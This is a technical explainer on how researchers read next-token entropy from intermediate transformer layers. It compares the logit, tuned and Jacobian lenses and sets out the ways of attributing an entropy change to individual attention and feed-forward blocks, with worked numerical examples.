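# How attention and feed-forward blocks change a transformer's next-token uncertainty from layer to layer

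## Entropy, layers and the blocks that change them

A transformer language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a current model's vocabulary often holds more than 100,000 of them. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token position at a time. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over the vocabulary. Researchers can also compute the entropy of a provisional prediction read from the middle of the stack, and several groups have used this to work out which blocks widen the set of candidate tokens and which narrow it. This requires access to a model's internal vectors, so the studies use open-weight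 models, mostly with about 10 billion parameters or fewer.

### From embedding to prediction

When a transformer processes the text "The capital of France is", the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of "is", which the model looks up in an embedding table with one vector per vocabulary entry. This vector doesn't yet carry any information about France or capitals.

The first layer's attention block then computes a set of weights over this position and all earlier ones. It takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions and adds the result to the vector at "is". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and their results are summed. Information moves between positions only in attention blocks, so "France" can influence the prediction only through them. The feed-forward block then passes the updated vector at "is" through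 a small network that takes no input from other positions, and adds the output to that vector. Each later layer repeats both steps with its own parameters.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement in terms that later work has adopted. It calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Blocks read from the stream and write to it by adding a vector. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by writing the negative of what an earlier block had written.

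In symbols, let $h_0$ be the embedding, $a_l$ the attention write of layer $l$ and $f_l$ its feed-forward write. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, set out the forward pass in essentially this form:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + f_l, \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + f_l)$$

The last residual vector is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all writes. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Tan and colleagues studied, has 36 layers and so 72 writes. The sum is exact, but each write depends on the earlier ones because the block computes it from a rescaled copy of everything already in the stream.

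Three operations turn $h_L$ into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales the vector, which affects how confident the prediction comes out. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, converts the rescaled vector into one score per token, the logit $z_i$. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds relative to each other token by $e$, or about 2.7.

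### Shannon entropy and the number of candidates

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a number that would express how uncertain an outcome is when one knows only the probabilities. Shannon asked that it vary continuously with the probabilities, and that with equally likely outcomes it grow with their number. He also asked for consistency under splitting. If one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the total should equal the uncertainty of the first plus the average uncertainty of the second. Only one formula satisfies all of this, up to the choice of unit:

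$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. $H$ is zero only when a single token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\ln |V|$, when all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.9 nats. $H$ always rises when probability moves from a likelier token to a less likely one and their probabilities end up closer together.

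For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy is 0.83 nats, and the maximum for three tokens is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats.

Nats are hard to picture, so many authors instead report $\exp(H)$, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Here it is 2.3. At some positions in real text, this value is close to the actual number of plausible next tokens. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, computed it for two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that near-uniform predictions cluster at the whole numbers from 1 to 5, with another visible group around 10. The group around 10 comes largely from places such as dates, timestamps and random IDs, where any of the ten digits could follow.

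In other cases, the effective number of candidates can be misleading. Suppose one token has 90 per cent of the probability and the other 149,999 tokens share the remaining 10 per cent evenly. The entropy is then 1.52 nats and the effective number of candidates is 4.6, although only one token is likely. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the 30 most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, which would reduce the number here to almost exactly 1. Entropies over the full vocabulary and over a truncated one are therefore not interchangeable, and they differ most when a long tail of unlikely tokens holds a substantial share of the probability.

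Low entropy values are easier to interpret. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) includes a lemma showing that the most likely token always has a probability of at least $\exp(-H)$. This is because $H$ is the average of $-\ln p_i$, and the most likely token has the smallest $-\ln p_i$. At an entropy of 0.1 nats, the most likely token therefore has a probability of at least 90 per cent. At 3 nats the lower bound is only 5 per cent, which is too low to be informative.

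### What the measurement asks

In the earlier example, three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. If another block's write to the stream raises the first logit by 1 (ignoring normalisation), the leading token becomes more probable and the entropy falls to 0.52 nats. If the write raises the second logit by 1 instead, the top two tokens tie at a probability of 0.47 each and the entropy rises to 0.89 nats.

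A real model makes dozens of such writes at every position. Somewhere between the embedding of "is" and the final prediction, the distribution has to become concentrated on "Paris" or whatever else the model predicts. To find out which blocks raised or lowered the entropy along the way, and at what depth, researchers need a rule for turning an intermediate vector into probabilities and a definition of the entropy before and after a block, and published studies differ on both.

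Low entropy means that the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) lists confident fabrication among the known failures of entropy as a warning signal. It adds that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions also produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy doesn't distinguish an honest refusal from a confidently stated fact.

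High entropy is also ambiguous. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that the probability may be spread over different answers or over different spellings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "paris". Under Shannon's splitting rule, the entropy over tokens equals the entropy over answers plus the average entropy over ways of writing each answer. A model that is certain of Paris but splits its probability equally between two spellings has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, all of it from the choice of spelling.

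### Other quantities with the same name

Predictive entropy is the entropy of a next-token distribution. Several other measurements are also called entropy, because Shannon's formula applies to any set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and a transformer contains many such sets.

An entropy profile holds the position in the text fixed and varies the layer, but one can also follow the predictive entropy of the final output from token to token as the text grows. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that this output entropy stays near zero at most steps and spikes at a few. "Entropy falls" can therefore mean that a model becomes more certain as it writes or that a single prediction becomes more certain from layer to layer, and neither implies the other.

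Attention weights also sum to one, and their entropy describes how evenly a head spreads its weight over the positions it can attend to. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) recorded attention entropy and output entropy while four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible but false answers. The models always output their most likely token. Between the first and last fifths of the generated text, attention entropy rose in all four models, while output entropy fell in two and rose in two.

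| Model | Change in attention entropy | Estimated rise in its maximum | Change in output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +0.67 | +1.5 | −0.39 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.57 | +1.5 | +0.49 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | +0.28 | +0.8 | −0.53 |
| Qwen-1.7B | +0.72 | +1.8 | +0.26 |

Most of the rise in attention entropy that Adeseye and colleagues report is probably an effect of length, though they take it to mean that attention becomes more diffuse towards the end of an answer. With $N$ visible positions the maximum attention entropy is $\ln N$, and $N$ grows with every token, so the raw value tends to drift upward. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, divide by $\ln N$ for this reason, but Adeseye and colleagues use the raw value. The table's third column is a rough estimate of how far the maximum rose, based on the prompt and answer lengths that Adeseye and colleagues report.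 In every model the measured increase is about 40 per cent of that estimate, and the trend nearly vanishes after division by $\ln N$.

The split in output entropy doesn't depend on that correction, and it shows that the two quantities need not move together. Li and colleagues compared them more directly and found a correlation of only −0.19 between attention entropy and predictive entropy over 97,995 generated tokens, so a linear fit on one would account for less than 4 per cent of the variance in the other. A head can concentrate on two or three earlier words when the next token is highly uncertain, or spread its weight over a whole paragraph when the next token is nearly certain.

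Matrix entropy is further removed from next-token uncertainty because it uses neither the unembedding nor the vocabulary, and so involves no prediction. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) stack the residual vectors of all the tokens in a prompt into a matrix $Z$, with one row per token, and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$. They divide the eigenvalues by their total so that they sum to one, then apply Shannon's formula to get the matrix entropy. The value is high when the token vectors point in many different directions and low when a few directions account for nearly all of their combined squared length.

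On Wikipedia text, Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy dipped sharply at middle depth in Pythia, a family of decoder-only transformers. The dip was deeper in the larger of the models they tested, which ranged from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, a transformer that processes a whole text in both directions, and Mamba, which has no attention, had a flatter curve. Within layers, the raw outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks showed only mild compression, and the marked drop appeared after the model had added those outputs to the residual stream. Their plot for this step shows effective rank, a related count of directions, although they describe it as entropy. They concluded that the residual connections drive the dip and suggested that these connections act as a kind of noise filter.

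*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the first study, attributes the dip to the first token of the text, whose residual vector grows in the early layers to a thousand or more times its usual length. The dip therefore may not mean that the model narrows its options halfway up, or that the addition step causes the narrowing. If one vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, it accounts for 99.99 per cent of the total squared length, and the matrix entropy is close to zero regardless of the other vectors. In Llama 3 8B, removing only what the first layer's feed-forward block writes at the first token kept the matrix entropy near 0.5 bits, whereas it otherwise dropped to 0.02.

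This also suggests why the drop appeared only after the addition. Most blocks in the middle of the stack write vectors of ordinary size, but they add them to a stream that still contains the enormous vector from the early layers. The drop therefore mostly reflects the length of one vector at the start of the text, and is not evidence that any block has narrowed the choice of next token at "is".

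## Reading a next-token distribution from an intermediate layer

A transformer computes a next-token distribution only from its last residual vector. To calculate entropy at an earlier layer, such as layer 12, researchers need a readout, which is a rule for turning that layer's residual vector into next-token probabilities. The table lists four readouts. In it, $h_l$ is the residual vector after layer $l$, $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalisation.

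| Readout | Formula | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$ | None |
| Direct readout | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_l)$ | None |
| Tuned lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$ | Train a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer |
| Jacobian lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$ | Average derivatives over about 1,000 prompts to get $J_l$ |

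All four methods use the model's own unembedding and differ only in how they process the vector before applying it. Those differences can change the measured entropy by several nats, and can make one method show a fall between two layers where another shows a rise.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the operations that normally follow a transformer's last layer and applies them to the vector from an earlier layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, residual vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

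The results often made sense, though in very early layers the leading token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". In later layers it tended to be a word of the right grammatical type, and then a good guess. For example, the leading continuation of "an aut" was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final top token and found that it was usually among the leading candidates by the middle layers.

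This method isn't guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, which would make every intermediate readout meaningless. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its vectors this way. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

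In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the logit lens as setting every write after layer $l$ to zero. No writes remain after the last layer, so the reading there is the model's actual output. At earlier layers, the reading relies on the later writes being small or averaging out.

The lens needs no training, only one multiplication by the unembedding matrix per layer. In the largest GPT-2, this matrix has about 80 million entries, so reading all 48 layers takes some 3.9 billion multiplications per token position, roughly two and a half times as many as running the model itself. Current hardware can still do this for thousands of tokens in minutes.

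The lens fails on some models newer than GPT-2. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant that first passes the vector through the last transformer layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the current input token rather than a plausible next one. Entropy computed from such a layer mostly reflects how closely the vector still resembles the current token.

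Even where the tokens look reasonable, the probabilities can be systematically off. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over a large sample of text, did the same for the final output, and compared the two averages using the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits, or about 2.8 to 3.5 nats. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits. GPT-Neo is one of the lens's worst cases, so the figure isn't typical, but it shows how inaccurate the lens can be without the entropy revealing the error.

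### Why the final normalisation matters

Tan and colleagues use a still simpler readout for what they call internal policy entropy. They multiply the residual vector by the unembedding and skip the final normalisation. Their analysis of Qwen3-4B took 209 seconds on a machine with eight A100 processors, so compute time is no obstacle here either. However, skipping the normalisation makes the entropy depend on the length of the vector.

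The Qwen and Llama models in their study use RMSNorm. It divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its $d$ coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_j$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

If $h$ doubles in length, the numerator and the denominator both double, so the result stays the same. Without this step, every logit would double too.

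To see what that does to entropy, multiply a set of logits $z_i$ by a factor $c$. The probabilities are then $p_i = e^{c z_i}/Z$ with $Z = \sum_j e^{c z_j}$, and the entropy is

$$H = \ln Z - c\,\langle z \rangle,$$

where $\langle z \rangle = \sum_i p_i z_i$ is the average logit under those probabilities. The derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $c$ is $\langle z \rangle$, and the derivative of $\langle z \rangle$ is the variance of $z$ under the same probabilities. The two $\langle z \rangle$ terms cancel, which leaves

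$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -c\,\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

A variance can't be negative, so entropy falls as the logits grow, unless they are all equal.

The logits 2, 1 and 0 used earlier give an entropy of 0.83 nats. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking but lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats. Multiplying the original logits by four lowers it to 0.09, and halving them raises it to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10. The vector points in the same direction in all four cases, so a readout with RMSNorm would give the same entropy for each.

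This would be harmless if residual vectors kept the same length from layer to layer, but there is good reason to expect them to grow. When a block adds a write $w$ to the stream,

$$\|h + w\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|w\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot w,$$

so the vector gets longer unless the write points far enough against it. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the last term close to zero. If all 72 writes in Qwen3-4B were equally long and mutually perpendicular, their sum would be about 8.5 times as long as any one of them. In the Qwen3 models, Tan and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's write and the stream it joins, and found that attention writes consistently point partly along the stream. Such a write always lengthens the vector, and by more than a perpendicular write of the same size.

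At the first token of a text, the vector's length grows a thousandfold. This turns a gap of 0.01 between two logits into a gap of 10, so the direct readout assigns nearly all the probability to one token, whatever the vector's direction.

A longer vector takes larger writes to redirect, but length alone doesn't make the output more certain, because the final normalisation removes it before the unembedding. When entropy falls steadily under the direct readout, it may therefore be because the candidates are narrowing, the vector is lengthening, or both. A difference between two model families is ambiguous in the same way, because their vectors may grow at different rates.

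The problem is clearest at the last layer, where the direct readout gives $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_L)$ but the model samples from $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$, so the profile doesn't end at the entropy of the model's output. The two distributions may also rank the tokens differently. Dividing by the vector's size scales every logit by the same factor, which preserves their order, but the direct readout also omits the gains $g_j$, which weight some coordinates more than others.

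Tan and colleagues deliberately omitted the normalisation. They found that it made the entropy curves less stable and harder to interpret, and that their reinforcement learning on intermediate layers worked better without it. They also wanted to treat each hidden state as a distribution to optimise, whereas the logit lens was meant for inspecting likely tokens. None of this shows that normalisation distorts the entropy. Smooth curves are weak evidence because a steady increase in the vector's length would smooth them on its own. Reporting the length beside each entropy, or first rescaling every vector to a common length, would separate the effect of length from other causes of smoothness and take almost no extra computation.

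### The tuned lens and what it adds

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to fix two weaknesses in the logit lens. The logit lens leaves out the average of the updates that later blocks add, which may be far from zero. The tuned lens adds a learned vector $b_l$ to account for this average. The same direction can also play different roles at different layers. In Pythia 12B, for example, two coordinates become very large at layer 4 and dominate the variation between vectors. The tuned lens therefore uses a learned matrix $A_l$ to map each layer's coordinates to the ones that the unembedding uses.

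The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the readout $q_l$ comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p_L$, averaged over a large sample of text:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,q_l)\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the word that came next, so training does not reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacks. $A_l$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged, and training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses for one model took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, so a fine-tuned model may not need its own lens.

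In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias, so it indicates more accurately what the model will eventually output. However, this kind of accuracy has a side effect when the lens is used to measure entropy.

Suppose an early vector is the same in two contexts, but the model ends up certain of "Paris" in one and "Rome" in the other. The tuned lens has to give the same distribution for both, and the average KL divergence is lowest when it gives each city a probability of one half. That distribution has an entropy of 0.69 nats, although the model's final entropy is zero in both contexts. The tuned lens thus measures how well a linear map can predict the final distribution from the vector. Part of its entropy reflects computation that the later layers have yet to do, and a fall in entropy between two layers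 means the outcome has become easier to predict.

If a vector carries no information about the context, the tuned lens can do no better than reproduce the model's average output, in which common tokens such as "the" and "," have the most weight. It can do much of this through the learned offset $b_l$ alone. This matters for interpreting a result in Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, where common tokens dominate the early layers under the tuned lens. They interpret this as the model making statistical guesses before it has taken in the context, and they ran several checks on whether the lens itself was responsible.

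They first compared each token's average probability under each lens with its average at the final layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the two matched closely under the tuned lens, so it does not exaggerate common tokens overall. The logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. But training rewards the tuned lens for matching the average output, so a lens that supplied the token frequencies itself would also pass this test.

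Gupta and colleagues then retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. It remained the second most common top-ranked token in early layers, so the loss's emphasis on frequent tokens probably doesn't explain why they dominate there. However, the test reduced the weight of only one frequent token. They also argue that a training bias would appear at every layer, whereas common tokens dominate only in early ones. This isn't conclusive either, because a lens predicts something closer to its average output where the vector is least informative. A more direct test would be to give the lens the layer's average vector, since the top-ranked tokens would then not depend on the context.

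Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. In Pythia 160M, they also replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. The lens's distribution and the model's output shifted in similar directions, more so at later layers, and agreement was somewhat better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

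Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens's readings matched the model's behaviour. They took the vector from a run on a sentiment question and pasted it, at the same layer, into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. In three of four models, the answers switched at about the depth where the lens's top tokens first included only valid options. The exception was Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which wasn't an option, remained among the lens's top tokens.

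So the lens uses features that the model also uses, and its most probable tokens can track a real change in the model's behaviour. None of these experiments tests whether the entropy of the lens's distribution is right.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in coordinates without training towards the final answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic, mainly for work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ask how a small change to a vector at layer $l$ and position $t$ would change the last residual vector at the same position and at every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this for one prompt. The lens uses the average:

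$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The average is over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ and a thousand prompts that resemble training text. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Fitting needs no training loop, but computing a full Jacobian takes about one backward pass for each coordinate of the final vector, so fitting takes far more compute than reading a distribution.

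The method assumes that one linear map per layer can stand in for all later layers in every context. Gurnee and colleagues found that it agrees closely with the logit lens in the last several layers and gives interpretable words at depths where the logit lens doesn't. In roughly the first third of the model, its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

They also found the tuned lens less useful than either of the others for inspecting intermediate steps. When a model has to work something out without writing down its working, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final output and miss those steps. That is a defect for someone looking for intermediate concepts, but it is close to what the lens is trained to do, and it suits someone who wants to predict the next token.

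The Jacobian lens has the opposite limitation. It averages over later positions, so a token scores highly if the vector makes the model more likely to produce it now or at some later point. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to silently evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the leading tokens went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as depth increased, and switched to "edly", the actual next token, only in the final layers. At a layer where "seven" leads, low entropy would not measure how certain the model is of "edly".

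Averaging over the current position alone would remove the future tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried this variant and found the same qualitative results, but its entropy would still need validating. A linear approximation to the later layers normally has a matrix and a constant term, and the Jacobian lens keeps only the matrix. The resulting scores are useful for ranking tokens, but the method does not fit their spread to the model's actual uncertainty.

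The R-lens refines the Jacobian lens by changing only how derivatives pass backwards through the network. It treats the denominator of each normalisation as constant, replaces the feed-forward block's curved activation function with a linear map for each input, and splits the effect evenly between two branches where the block multiplies them. These changes reduce the errors that build up over many layers. For the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens but takes 20 layers to appear with the ordinary Jacobian lens. The advantage is largest in the biggest model tested, which has 284 billion parameters, and absent in the smallest ones. Like the Jacobian lens, the R-lens averages over future tokens, so its entropy is no easier to interpret.

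The Jacobian lens does not always improve on the logit lens. In one replication, it was worse at recovering the model's own top token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which should be its strength. However, the replication fitted the lens on 30 sequences and then on 150, far fewer than the original thousand prompts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a reason to test the Jacobian lens on each new model, but it is weak evidence about large models.

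### Where the lenses disagree

The logit lens and the tuned lens differ most in early layers. Gupta and colleagues grouped each model's tokens by how often they appear in English Wikipedia, then recorded which group the leading token came from at every layer. With the tuned lens, the leading token at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most leading tokens in early layers came from outside the 1,000 most common.

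Gupta and colleagues attribute the logit-lens result to a failure to decode the vector. This is plausible, because about 98 per cent of a 50,000-token vocabulary lies outside the top 1,000, so a token chosen at random would nearly always be rare. The tuned-lens result calls for the same caution, because a tuned lens that got no information from the vector would nearly always give a common token. The vectors are the same in both cases, so the apparent preference for rare or common tokens depends on the readout.

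The effect on entropy can be large. In Wikipedia text, the ten most common tokens account for roughly 24 per cent of all token occurrences, the next 90 for 18 per cent, the next 900 for another 18 per cent and the rest for about 40 per cent. Any distribution with those shares over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of at most about 8.2 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform distribution. A tuned lens that simply reproduced token frequencies would therefore give an entropy at least 2.6 nats below the maximum, even if no block had used the context to rule out any tokens.

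The logit lens and the tuned lens agree more closely on the broad course of a prediction, at least in GPT-2. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both to GPT-2 Small and found the same three phases. Top-token accuracy rose by 1 to 2 per cent per layer at first and by 5 to 6 per cent in layers 7 to 9, before a distinct final phase. However, these results measure accuracy rather than entropy, and the logit lens already works well on this model.

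In the broadest recent comparison, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find out when a model settles on an answer while writing out its reasoning. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer token had a probability above 0.3. They then repeated the measurement with Patchscopes, which copies an internal vector into a separate prompt and has the model describe its content in words.

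Over 8,864 reasoning steps from three models, the logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6 per cent of steps at middle depth and 74.7 per cent at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative. The final-layer figure suggests a further explanation, because the logit lens there gives the model's own output distribution and so can't be wrong about the next token. Patchscopes must be picking up answers that the vector contains but that the model isn't about to write, so the agreement rate doesn't measure the logit lens's accuracy.

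Agreement with the tuned lens was much higher, at 99.2 per cent or more in four combinations of model and benchmark. Li, Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the logit lens introduces no systematic bias, but that would be too strong a conclusion for entropy. They trained the tuned lenses on only 30 examples, so these may have stayed close to the logit lens. More importantly, a yes/no label leaves out most of the distribution. When the answer has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats if one other token has the rest, and 5.30 nats if 10,000 other tokens share it evenly. Both cases count as "yes", so two lenses could agree on every step while their entropies differed by more than 4 nats.

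### Choosing a readout

For next-token entropy, the logit lens with the model's own final normalisation is the best default. It needs no training, changes in vector length don't affect it, and its entropy at the last layer must equal that of the model's output, which makes coding errors easy to catch. Before interpreting how entropy changes across layers, researchers should repeat the bias test from Belrose and colleagues at each layer and exclude those where the lens's average distribution is far from the final one. This would exclude most layers in models such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM, so the tuned lens is the better main method for them.

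Where the tuned lens and the direct readout both work, it is worth running both, because they fail for different reasons and a rise or fall in entropy that appears under each is much less likely to come from the readout. If only the tuned lens shows a fall, the final prediction may have become easier to forecast without the current candidates having narrowed. If only the direct readout shows a fall, vector length is the first thing to check. The Jacobian lens is better reserved for finding which concepts a layer contains. No one has yet validated the entropy of any readout in roughly the first third of the layers, so a claim that early blocks widen or narrow the choice of next token should name the lens that produced it.

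## Assigning an entropy change to one block

A readout gives the entropy of a single vector, so measuring a block's effect on entropy requires comparing two readings. Because researchers have compared different pairs, the same block can appear to lower entropy under one definition and raise it under another, even when the model, text and readout are the same.

Let $h$ be the residual vector just before a block writes to it, $w$ the vector the block adds, and $H(v)$ the entropy of the next-token distribution that the readout produces from a vector $v$. The table lists four quantities and their values in the example that follows.

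| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example (nats) | Do the values for all blocks sum to the total change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise change | $H(h+w)-H(h)$ | −0.25 | Yes, exactly |
| Isolated-write comparison | $H(w)-H(\mathrm{norm}(h))$ | +0.45 | No |
| Entropy of the write alone | $H(w)$ | 0.98 | No |
| First-order estimate | $-\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p,\,\Delta z)$ | −0.30 | Only approximately |

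### A worked example

In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a state with logits 3, 1 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 and an entropy of 0.524 nats. A block's write adds 1 to the first logit and leaves the others unchanged. The example ignores normalisation, so the write's logits add directly to the state's.

After the write, the logits are 4, 1 and 0, and the leading token has a probability of 0.936. The entropy is now 0.274, so the stepwise change is −0.250.

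The isolated-write comparison applies the readout to the write alone. The write's logits are 1, 0 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212 and an entropy of 0.975. Subtracting the state's entropy of 0.524 gives a rise of 0.451.

The signs differ because the write favours a token that already leads. Adding the write raises that token's probability further, which lowers the entropy. On its own, the write only mildly favours that token, so its distribution is more spread out than that of the confident state it is added to.

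The isolated-write comparison can also fail to show the direction of an effect. If the write subtracts 1 from the first logit instead of adding 1, the leading token becomes less likely and the stepwise change becomes a rise of 0.308. The isolated-write comparison gives a rise of 0.493, almost the same as for the write that strengthened the leading token.

Comparing the entropy of a block's write alone with the entropy of the state can miss an effect entirely. If the state has logits 3, 3 and 0, two tokens are tied and the entropy is 0.791. Adding a write of 0, −3 and 0 suppresses the second token, which breaks the tie and lowers the entropy by 0.424. But the write alone ties the first and third tokens and has the same entropy as the original state, so the comparison gives zero. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this kind of suppression in real models.

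### The stepwise change

To find out which blocks widen or narrow the choice of next token, the stepwise change is the best default. It compares two states that the model actually passes through, and its values add up. Let $s_0$ be the embedding and $s_k$ the stream after the $k$-th write. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2L}\left[H(s_k)-H(s_{k-1})\right]=H(s_{2L})-H(s_0),$$

because each intermediate reading appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, this takes 73 readings and gives 72 changes. If the entropy starts at 11 nats and ends at 1, the changes must sum to −10, however unevenly the blocks share them.

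*Entropy-Lens* (2025) applies the logit lens to the residual stream after each complete layer, which gives one entropy change per layer. Another reading between the attention and feed-forward blocks splits that change into one for each block. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) takes readings before, between and after the two blocks, but it measures effective rank, a count of the directions the vectors occupy, rather than next-token entropy.

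The stepwise change measures only the immediate effect of a block's write on the readout. If a block writes something that doesn't change the current distribution but that a later block uses to settle the prediction, this measure assigns the entire resulting entropy change to the later block.

### Reading a write on its own

Tan and colleagues measure whole layers stepwise, as $H(h_l)-H(h_{l-1})$, but use the isolated-write comparison for the two blocks within a layer:

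$$\Delta H_{\mathrm{attn}}^l=H(a_l)-H(\mathrm{norm}(h_{l-1})),\qquad \Delta H_{\mathrm{ffn}}^l=H(f_l)-H(\mathrm{norm}(h_{l-1}+a_l))$$

Here, norm is the normalisation at the entrance to each block, and $H$ comes from the direct readout, which omits the final normalisation. Tan and colleagues wanted to separate what happens inside a block from the effects of normalisation and the residual connection. They interpret a positive entropy change as a sign that the block expands exploration, a change near zero as a sign that it uses existing knowledge, and a negative change as a sign that it makes the model converge.

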